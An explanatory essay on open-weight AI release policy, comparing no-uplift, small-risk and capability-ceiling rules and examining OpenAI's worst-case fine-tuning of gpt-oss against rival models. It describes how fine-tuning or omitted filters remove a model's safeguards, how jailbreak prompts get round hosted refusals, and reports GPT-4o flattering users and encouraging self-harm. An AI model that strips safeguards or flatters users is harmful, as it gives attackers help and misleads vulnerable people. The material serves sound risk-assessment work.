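# Open-weight AI releases: should the rule be no uplift at all?

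## What is being argued about when a developer considers releasing a model's weights?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all published such models. A developer cannot reverse the decision to publish a model's weights. That decision is hardest when the new model does slightly better on tests of dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computer networks or working with pathogens, than the best model the public can already download, but somewhat worse than the best models that companies offer only through their own servers.

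DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its downloadable models, addressed this case in a policy of 3 December 2026. The company sorts its unreleased models into three tiers, according to Liu's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), published by the business outlet Yicai. The middle tier holds models that match or beat the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the most capable models in existence. For these, DeepSeek requires an extra analysis against its red lines (the outcomes it treats as unacceptable) and approval from an internal ethics committee. It compares models separately in each area of risk because a model can trail the leaders in general rankings and still show a worrying ability at one specific task, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains.

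That is one company's procedure. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes an industry without shared standards, where each developer relies on its own judgment.

### What publication gives away

Current AI models are neural networks, programs that compute an answer by passing numbers through many layers of connections. A weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, example by example, until the outputs become useful. For leading models this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The trained weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model without repeating the training.

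Developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and other components, so many writers on the subject avoid the looser phrase "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reserves "open-weight" for models whose parameters people can download and freely modify, because the ability to modify them creates the particular difficulties of governing such models.

Most people use a model without ever having its weights. They type into a website, or their software sends a request through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), and the company's computers run the model and return the answer. Some companies also let customers further train a copy that stays on the company's machines. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the important boundary at the point where the weights become downloadable. Before then, the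 developer can update its safety filters, revoke a customer's access, watch for suspicious patterns of use or switch the system off, but it can do none of these things to copies that others hold. Exame reports that DeepSeek decides on hosted access and weight release separately, so approval for the website or the API does not authorise publication of the weights, and that the company plans to test candidates for download with the protections of its hosted service switched off.

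A developer cannot recall a model once its weights are public, as shown by two OpenAI releases that Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have issued a corrected version, but it could not have made anyone use it or retrieved the copies people already had. Hosting sites can take files down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse. It does not stop a motivated person from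 finding a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

A developer that keeps its weights private today can still publish them next year, but it cannot undo a release. This asymmetry bears on every argument about release.

Releasing the weights also leaves the developer unable to monitor how the model is used. A company that runs a model on its own servers can ask customers who they are, look for signs of abuse and close accounts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, points out that after an open release the developer can neither observe patterns of abuse nor trace a particular misuse to its source. The developer may therefore never learn that it underestimated the danger. It has to rely mostly on tests done before release, but Zhang quotes David Krueger,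 a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

Safeguards come in two kinds. Filters are separate programs that screen the user's request and the model's reply, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out. Refusals are behaviour that the developer has trained into the weights. Further training (fine-tuning) can undo them, sometimes with only a small number of harmful examples, and even fine-tuning on ordinary data for an innocent purpose can do so by accident. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will defeat any model's safeguards, so technical defences can at best make removing safeguards burdensome. The most promising defences are applied early. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful material from the training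 data resists later tampering about ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

Not every would-be attacker has to do the retraining, because one competent team can strip the refusals from a model and post the result for everyone else. The Centre for Future Generations reports thousands of such altered models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, including hundreds derived from OpenAI's gpt-oss release.

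Closed models are not necessarily safe either, because people can write prompts that get around a hosted model's refusals. The largest open-weight models also require expensive hardware and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect this danger to lie mainly with well-resourced groups. Even so, a developer that wants to know what it is releasing has to estimate the most harmful version a capable stranger could make from the weights, rather than judge only the version that refuses harmful requests. One way is worst-case fine-tuning, in which the developer trains its own model to do harm before release and measures the result.

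### The vocabulary of added risk

Much of the dispute turns on a few terms that people use loosely. The figures in the examples below are invented.

Uplift is how much better someone can carry out a task, here a dangerous one, with a model than without it. If 20 out of 100 volunteers can plan a difficult laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 26 out of another 100 can do it with the search engine and the model, the uplift is six percentage points. An experiment that compares two such groups is called an uplift study.

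The baseline is the set of tools and models that the assessor assumes are already available. In the example, it is the search engine. If the first group had also had the best downloadable model, more of them would probably have succeeded, and the measured uplift would have been smaller. The choice of baseline can therefore determine the test's result in advance.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to a stated baseline. If the chance of some catastrophe in a given year is 2 per cent with the tools now available, and releasing the weights would raise it to 2.1 per cent, the marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. Absolute risk is the total, here 2.1 per cent.

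Uplift concerns ability, and is related to risk but different from it. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so it also depends on how many people would attempt the harm and how well society can prevent it or recover. Six extra volunteers in a hundred may matter very little where suppliers screen every order for dangerous materials, but a good deal where nobody screens them.

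Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) did much to establish the practice of thinking about marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked how much risk open models add to that already posed by closed models and older technologies such as web search. On this view, a model that repeats biological information from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. They examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, but noted that this did not mean the studies were wrong. By January 2025, the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be evaluated in terms of marginal risk.

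Comparing one model's risk with another's is attractive partly because it is practical. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so nobody can reliably estimate the absolute risk from a model. A comparison is easier to make, even when the absolute probabilities remain unknown.

The last term, frontier-adjacent, describes a model close to, but not ahead of, the most capable models. DeepSeek's R1 was frontier-adjacent when it was released in January 2025, with results comparable to those of OpenAI's closed model o1 on several standard tests. Reasonable people disagree most about models of this kind because they offer a little more than the public could already download. A model far behind the frontier is unlikely to add much to what people can already do, while one well ahead of it plainly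 offers something new.

### Three rules for the same decision

One answer is to release the model if the added risk is small. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, for example, OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* goes further, arguing that regulators should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only where the risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome remedy exists. Its case rests partly on the benefits of open models, including for research and competition.

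A stricter answer is the no-uplift rule, under which a developer may release weights only if the model adds no dangerous capability to what is already available. Even a slight increase in danger means the weights stay private. Williams and colleagues mention a similar principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials as GAMAB, under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

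The remaining answer is an absolute ceiling, a level of dangerous capability above which a developer does not release a model's weights, whatever other developers have released. Tse and colleagues propose a framework with red lines that can serve as such a ceiling. They recommend that a developer suspend or postpone the release of any model that crosses a red line, for instance in cyber offence or biology, until it has evaluated the model again.

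The rules can lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose that on a test of dangerous capability, marked out of 100, the best downloadable model scores 40, the developer's new model 43 and the best closed model 55. The no-uplift rule forbids release. The small-risk rule permits it only if a three-point increase counts as small. A capability ceiling would permit release if it were set at 50 but not at 42.

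The no-uplift rule is not always the strictest of the three, though. If the new model scored 39 instead, it would add nothing to what is already available, at least on this one test (a real model might be weaker overall but stronger at some particular step). The no-uplift rule would therefore allow its release, even if a score of 39 is already alarming, while a ceiling of 35 would block it. DeepSeek's policy combines both approaches, using a comparison with other models to decide how much scrutiny a release needs and red lines to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

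Behind the choice of rule lie two arguments about what a single developer's decision can achieve.

The negligible-effect argument is that other developers have already published similar models, or soon will, and that people with bad intentions will use those if they cannot get this one. Keeping the weights private would therefore deprive everyone else of a useful model while making the world hardly any safer.

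The reply is that such releases can form a cascade, in which each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last and each developer justifies its release by pointing to the previous one, but the small increases add up to a large one. The increases can then continue without limit unless developers share a norm that stops them.

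## Added risk compared with what?

A developer that justifies a release by comparing it with the previous one is using the previous model as its baseline, so it counts only the risk the new model adds to what is already available. Someone who uses a search engine as the baseline will find far more added risk from the same test, and neither of them is mistaken.

### Where the comparison came from

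Marginal-risk analysis of AI borrows from threat modelling in computer security, where defenders write down who might attack a system, by what route and with what resources, and what defences already exist. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues adapted this practice to an argument over open release that had run since 2019, in which each side could cite a case. That year OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, smallest version first, partly because it feared mass-produced disinformation, and it found no evidence of misuse during those months. In 2022 Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and users easily got round its filters to make pornographic pictures, some resembling real people who had not consented.

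In the dispute over biological weapons, Gopal and colleagues showed in 2023 that an open language model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but this finding involved no comparison with other sources. Critics answered, correctly, that the same information was on the internet. Two studies published in 2024, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, made the comparison directly and found that a language model did not significantly improve people's access to such information over the internet alone. Those findings apply to the models of that period and do not carry over to stronger ones.

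### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues divided the analysis into six steps and tried them on two kinds of misuse, including automated searches for software flaws.

The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and how. "Cybersecurity" is too broad, since finding flaws and writing malicious software need separate analyses. The analyst then describes the risk that exists without open models. For example, attackers have long had tools for finding flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks. The third step is to describe existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, and many pay outsiders who report flaws to them.

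The fourth step is the first at which the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had successfully used an open model to automate the search for flaws. They also gave faulty code to the closed model ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2, and both found the flaw. The company behind a closed model could not easily have blocked the request, because honest programmers ask the same question.

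The fifth step considers how hard it would be to defend against any new risk. Here defenders can run the same models, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The sixth is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in this area, but that conclusion depends on their assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not shift the balance sharply towards attackers.

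By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk considerable in their other case, sexual images of people made without their consent. People could already make such images with Photoshop and face-swapping programs, but someone can train an open image model to depict a particular person, and anyone who then obtains that version can use it with little skill. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is impractical, although platforms can act against the images and against model versions built to make them.

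The seven earlier studies they reviewed each covered a different kind of misuse, and a study did not have to compare open models with anything else to be included. They judged the fourth step, evidence of added risk, to be absent from four of the studies and incomplete in two more. Musser's study of disinformation showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the probably larger cost of spreading it through accounts that evade moderation. Gopal and colleagues did not examine how a lone attacker might proceed without a model, or whether controls on buying raw materials would stop one. Only the study by Thiel and colleagues, on child sexual abuse material, was judged to have completed the step. It established a baseline, finding that less than 1 per cent of the material on dedicated forums was photorealistic and computer-generated, and traced most of the generated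 images to the Stable Diffusion models.

In the framework's second and third steps, "existing" means existing without open models, which has caused trouble since. The framework therefore measures what open models add as a group, whereas a developer deciding on a single release usually asks what that model adds to a world that already has many open models. The second quantity is much smaller, but people call both quantities marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues allowed for other baselines, even hypothetical ones, and did not offer the framework as a complete rule for release, since it provides no way to weigh benefits against risks.

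### Five baselines and the case for each

The widest comparison is with a world that has no AI models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to make it. Analysts break an attack into steps and use historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review to estimate the figures for attackers who have no language model. They then estimate the same figures for attackers who have one. The difference is AI's whole contribution, measured from a baseline that does not change as more models are released. The method works less well for scenarios in which an AI system itself escapes human control, because a world without AI has no such risk to compare with. The comparison also becomes more artificial as attackers and defenders come to rely on AI.

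A second option is to fix the baseline at a past year, including the models available then. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, lists consistency and clear benchmarks as advantages of this approach. When the report came out, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments. The report also warns that threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a developer that keeps to an old standard may fall behind rivals that do not. That developer may be unable to maintain the standard for long unless the industry or governments adopt a common one.

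The easiest comparison is with the developer's own previous model. The developer has full access to both models and can run identical tests on them, and the result shows what the latest round of training achieved. Williams and colleagues cite the UK AI Safety Institute's 2024 evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example. But this comparison measures only one company's progress, and a developer that has fallen behind can improve its model greatly and still offer attackers nothing new.

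If the concern is what attackers can obtain today, the baseline should also include competitors' closed models, since anyone with an account can query them. A developer that ignored them might withhold a useful model to keep attackers from getting help that a rival already sells. But each company's standard then depends on how its rivals behave. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies also count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

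Existing open-weight models are the closest comparison for a decision about publishing weights. Attackers can download them, retrain them and keep them indefinitely. The developer can do the same to test them, without guessing at a rival's hidden safeguards. Release decisions also change this baseline more directly than any other, because every model released under it becomes part of it.

### Before AI or after it

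Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reduce the choice of baseline to two. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed leading developers' safety policies and found that companies were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they meant. A report of "little added risk" could therefore mean that a model is barely more dangerous than a search engine or barely more dangerous than last month's most dangerous model.

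A post-AI baseline can make a model look harmless. Suppose 10 in 100 volunteers can complete a dangerous task with a search engine, 50 with the best model already available and 52 with a new one. The new model adds 42 successes against the pre-AI baseline but only two against the post-AI baseline. The second figure leaves out the 40 successes that earlier models added, whether or not anyone ever judged that increase acceptable. Chen and Alaga worry that each model in a series may look safe by this measure while the total added risk becomes unacceptable.

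Their argument is about what the method permits, and they don't measure how much danger has built up. But the Frontier Model Forum, which represents companies that use such comparisons, acknowledges that danger could build up this way and calls it "risk creep". It adds that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone else by releasing a risky model.

Chen and Alaga recommend that companies specify their baseline, publish more about the factors behind their risk estimates, and prepare to bring down the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. They do not ask developers to abandon post-AI comparisons. The timing of the choice also matters, because a company that chooses its baseline after seeing the test results can pick one that gives the verdict it wants. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places the setting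 of criteria in the planning stage, before anyone identifies or analyses a risk.

### One model, four verdicts

Imagine that a developer wants to publish a model's weights and recruits groups of 100 moderately skilled volunteers to break into a practice computer network. In the group using the new model with its refusals removed, 46 succeed. The developer's policy is to withhold a model that adds more than 20 successes, seek outside review if it adds 6 to 20, release it with a published explanation if it adds 1 to 5, and release it without further steps if it adds none.

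| What the comparison group has | Successes in 100 | Added by the new model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine and ordinary tools, no AI | 15 | 31 | Withhold |
| The developer's previous model | 38 | 8 | Outside review |
| The best existing open-weight model | 44 | 2 | Release with explanation |
| A competitor's closed model, safeguards switched off | 58 | None (12 fewer) | Release |

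If a no-uplift rule used the best open-weight model as its baseline, the third verdict would change to "withhold". Using the baselines in the other rows would change the results again, so the rule is incomplete until someone specifies its baseline.

The additions are in numbers of successes rather than percentages, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends. The paper's reason is that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

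A difference is also harder to detect when the baseline is close to the new model. With 100 people in each group and success rates near one half, the measured difference has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Of the four comparisons, only the one with no AI shows a difference larger than that. Reducing the margin to two points would require nearly 5,000 volunteers in each group. A finding of "no significant uplift" over the best open model may therefore result from an experiment that was too small.

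### Equal skill, different access

The last row of the table compares the new open-weight model with the competitor's model with its safeguards switched off, which is an easy mistake to make in practice. Attackers can't use that version. They have to go through a public service that refuses some requests and closes some accounts. Suppose only 20 volunteers in 100 succeed that way. Measured against the public service, the new model adds 26 successes, and the verdict changes from "release" to "withhold", even though the competitor's model is equally capable in both comparisons.

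Tse and colleagues argue that a developer can tolerate a higher level of dangerous capability in a closed model because safeguards and restricted access reduce the risk. An open-weight release with the same capability is more likely to be misused, so its capability threshold should be lower.

All this depends on the safeguards working. If a prompt that defeats the refusals spreads online, the number of successes might jump from 20 to 50 until the owner fixes the fault or withdraws the model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against relying only on comparisons with other available models, because the owner of a closed model can withdraw it and the developer of an open one cannot. It especially criticizes developers that would justify each open release by its small increase in risk over their last one, which it calls "a slippery slope, and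 bad risk management policy".

Outsiders also struggle to tell how well a rival's safeguards work. Williams and colleagues note that companies keep some protections confidential and that a model's visible behaviour may not reveal all of them. A developer that underestimates its rival's safeguards will set its baseline for existing risk too high and so underestimate the risk its own model adds.

Even an accurate comparison with each existing model, one at a time, can miss the risk from using models together. Williams and colleagues point out that two models with slightly different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone. The new model might supply the one step that an attacker could not get from the others.

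### The lesson from trains and trams

Transport regulators have long used rules that compare a new system with existing ones. One is GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"). French law has a similar principle, GAME ("globally at least equivalent"), which requires any new metro or tram system, and any modified part of an old one, to be at least as safe overall for passengers, staff and third parties as what already exists. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from STRMTG, the state service that oversees the safety of such systems, explains how an operator can demonstrate this.

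The principle resembles the no-uplift rule in making the existing level of risk the limit, but STRMTG restricts which systems an operator may use for comparison. The older system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect, and it must resemble the new system in function and operating conditions. The operator must also account for any technical standards that have changed since the older system was designed. If the older system is unsatisfactory, matching it is not enough to get permission to operate.

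AI developers face no such test when they choose a baseline. They can use the best existing open-weight model simply because people can download it, and it may be only weeks old. The revised transport standards generally make the baseline safer, while a more dangerous AI release makes it less safe. Transport operators also submit their comparison to an approved independent assessor and, for projects that need authorisation, to the state. A developer that follows only its own policy judges the comparison itself.

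The two fields also differ in the kind of harm. STRMTG's guide covers accidents and excludes deliberate acts such as vandalism. We can predict a good deal about a tram's future accidents from its record over two years, but two years without known harm from an open-weight model may mean only that no capable attacker has yet tried to use it, or that nobody traced the harm to the model.

In France, STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) normally requires the reference for an automated road transport system to be a system of the same type. If there is neither an applicable standard nor an acceptable reference, the operator must analyse the risk from each hazard in detail. The equivalent for AI would be a model with a dangerous ability that no available model has. Its developer would have to assess the risk directly.

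Both French guides also forbid an argument that would be familiar to AI developers. When an operator shows that a new tram line is safe enough, it may not count any safety gained by drawing people out of their cars, which are more dangerous. The 2022 guide explains that if operators could count such gains, the safety of future systems would inevitably fall towards that of the more dangerous alternative.

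## What did OpenAI measure before it released gpt-oss?

OpenAI had to choose its baselines in the summer of 2025, as it prepared to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. It released both on 5 August, along with what is probably the most detailed public account of how a developer estimated the added risk from an open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the company used them. The scores are for the models of that summer, so they are a poor guide to what people can download now.

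Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually estimated possible harm by counting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues instead applied worst-case fine-tuning to the larger gpt-oss model in biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI kept those versions private. OpenAI left out a third area, AI's ability to speed up AI research, because gpt-oss was far below the company's threshold there and a little more training was unlikely to raise it to that level.

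### A ceiling and a comparison

OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could train gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability, a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices enough help to create a known biological threat. The threshold works like an absolute limit on capability.

OpenAI also asked whether publishing the weights would "significantly advance" the biological capabilities of open-weight models. This question concerns marginal risk, with existing open-weight models as the baseline. Wallace and colleagues gave such comparisons more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do little once the weights were public. A no-uplift rule could use the same baseline, but it would forbid any advance, however small.

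### The imagined attacker and the real rivals

How harmful a model can become depends on who retrains it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That budget is generous for retraining. OpenAI reports that the original training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

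The researchers used OpenAI's system for reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour succeeds. Few attackers have a system as good. They first made a version of the model that no longer refused dangerous requests, then trained further versions for each field. For biology, they used specialist material and let the model search the web, because OpenAI had found earlier that browsing raised scores on such tests. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

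OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528 (a May 2025 update of R1), Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It also compared gpt-oss with o3, its own closed model, which it had already judged to be below High. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was presumably below High too.

At first OpenAI mainly considered R1-0528 as the open-weight rival to gpt-oss. It added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when other companies released them partway through the assessment. OpenAI reports that these two models were so capable that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art in biology. The two releases helped settle the question in favour of publishing gpt-oss because they raised the baseline for comparison, although gpt-oss itself was no less capable than before.

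### What the biology tests found

OpenAI used four biology tests of its own and worked on four more with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new biotechnology. Most of the questions are harmless in themselves, but they cover skills that an attacker would also need, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed.

| Test | What the model has to do | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight rivals |
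|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that outsiders rarely have | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published laboratory procedures | Slightly ahead of R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Significantly ahead of the three |
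| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Answer questions on virology, work with pathogens, general laboratory methods and rare expertise | About 3 to 5 points ahead of R1-0528 with browsing |

The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three in-house tests. The two models scored about the same on SecureBio's tests.

OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned model with human experts. The model beat the expert baseline on long written answers but scored below it on finding errors in published procedures, even after OpenAI had trained it for that skill. On TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI set the threshold at 36.4 per cent, the 80th-percentile score among 12 scientists with doctorates, and no model reached it.

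TroubleshootingBench is also the test on which gpt-oss most clearly outperformed its open-weight rivals. Scientists wrote out 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online. They then described what would happen if someone got a step wrong, and the models had to identify the mistake. Gpt-oss beat the rivals by a statistically significant margin both before and after the special biology training, so that training cannot fully explain its lead.

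Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release of gpt-oss "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk ..." but does not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI published the weights despite this possible small increase over other open-weight models, so gpt-oss was not a no-uplift release by that comparison.

In the original abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the researchers wrote that their results had contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. In the 2026 version, for the machine-learning conference ICLR, they wrote instead that the results had led them to believe the net new harm was "limited". Neither statement is a claim that the harm was zero.

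### Why extra training did little for hacking

Fine-tuning barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the gain was smaller than the margin of error, and the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. OpenAI also tested the models on five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker has to chain several steps together. No model completed any of them unaided. Wallace and colleagues report that every model scored zero unless it had hints, but OpenAI states in the model card that none succeeded even with hints.

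The results in the two fields differed because most of the improvement in biology had come from removing refusals and adding web browsing. Gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tests, and even after training it did not try to browse in 74 per cent of attempts. It mostly failed for more general reasons. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Training on hacking puzzles did not fix those faults, but a better general-purpose model might not have them.

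An attacker could also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. That many attempts may be feasible for a well-resourced group privately searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with o3's, reasoning that even the most capable released models were still well below the High threshold. But a model can be well below that threshold and still be better at hacking than any model the public can download. The study therefore doesn't show whether gpt-oss added any hacking ability to what open-weight models already offered, which a developer bound by a no-uplift rule would have had to find out.

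### Which way the flaws push the result

OpenAI compared the most dangerous version of gpt-oss it could make with rival models that it had not retrained, because it lacked the capacity to retrain each one. In the in-house biology tests, the rivals also had no web browsing, while the fine-tuned gpt-oss did. Both differences exaggerate gpt-oss's lead, so an equal comparison would probably have shown a smaller increase in risk, and perhaps none. Wallace and colleagues tried to make up for part of this by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a web research service that its maker had implied was built on R1.

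This handicap strengthens OpenAI's finding that, on most tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without any special training. But it also makes the size of any lead less certain. On TroubleshootingBench, browsing may account for some of the difference, even if the answers were not online.

The lead of 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests is over R1-0528 alone, because SecureBio finished its analysis before the other two rivals came out. In its own follow-up tests, OpenAI found both to be competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. If either would have beaten R1-0528 on SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss's lead over the best open-weight model was smaller than 3 to 5 points. OpenAI was also unsure about the browsing software used with R1-0528. If that software worked badly, it would have lowered R1-0528's score and widened the gap. Outsiders will struggle to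 resolve these questions, because SecureBio keeps three of the four tests private.

Other flaws in the tests may make gpt-oss look safer than it is. An attacker with more varied training data or better supporting software might get more out of the weights than OpenAI did. Someone might also train it on the hazardous biology material that OpenAI filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI checked this indirectly by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model trained on about twice as much biology data. Gpt-oss did about as well, which suggests that adding the material back would not quickly improve it.

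The scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. Gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. If it is cheaper to run or simpler to retrain than its rivals, more people could misuse it even if their scores are identical. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk.

For the biology comparison with o3, OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to estimate the most an attacker could get by evading its safeguards. The comparison therefore understates what gpt-oss adds for someone who would otherwise use the public version of o3, which has safeguards.

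Wallace and colleagues also report that some of their confidence intervals were several points wide. This is because some tests had few questions. SecureBio removed the questions that needed images from its virology test, which left 101. By a rough calculation, a model that gets about half of these right has a 95 per cent margin of error of nearly 10 points either way, if each answer is simply right or wrong. With the 52 questions of TroubleshootingBench, the margin is about 14 points. Giving every model the same questions and averaging over several tests makes the comparison more precise, but chance could still account for much of a lead of 3 to 5 points.

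The effect of random error depends on what the developer has to prove. A noisy test helps a company that will release its model unless it finds a significant advance, but a company that has to show no increase at all would need far more data than OpenAI had. The published evidence supports a small increase much better than it supports no increase.

Even a precise score would not have measured uplift directly, because the tests involved no volunteers. A model with a four-point lead answered more questions correctly, but that does not mean four more people in every hundred could use it to carry out a dangerous task.

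### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside parties to examine its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI reports that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent.

METR published its own account of the work under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the text. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the published study and an earlier draft.

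METR's review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI would consider recommendations about drawing out dangerous abilities or adding tests, provided they concerned catastrophic risk and the company could carry them out within 14 working days. The early results METR saw came from a retrained o4-mini because OpenAI had not yet run the revised experiments on gpt-oss. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights, or consider an actor with more resources than the imagined attacker. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

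METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, while METR's table shows eight. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth. The review improved the study. An early version of ProtocolQA had overstated how well models performed, so OpenAI corrected the test and ran all the models again. It also trained gpt-oss on more material about finding errors in laboratory procedures, to make the worst case more demanding.

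METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. A model's score on it therefore seemed especially important to whether OpenAI would classify the model as High. One outside recommendation was to drop the test from the thresholds, on the grounds that it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it provided a signal the other tests did not.

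OpenAI only partly met one urgent request, which was for clear criteria for High. The company replied that it decides through a "holistic process" based on test results, likely threats and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had set them. Readers of the study therefore cannot check how close gpt-oss or o3 came to those thresholds, although they can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests.

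### After August 2025

Some of the findings quickly went out of date. Wallace and colleagues had used Cybench, a common test of hacking ability, to monitor the training of their cybersecurity model. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that Cybench scores rose from 10 per cent in early 2024 to 82 per cent in November 2025. Much of that rise came in the second half of 2025, around and after the release of gpt-oss.

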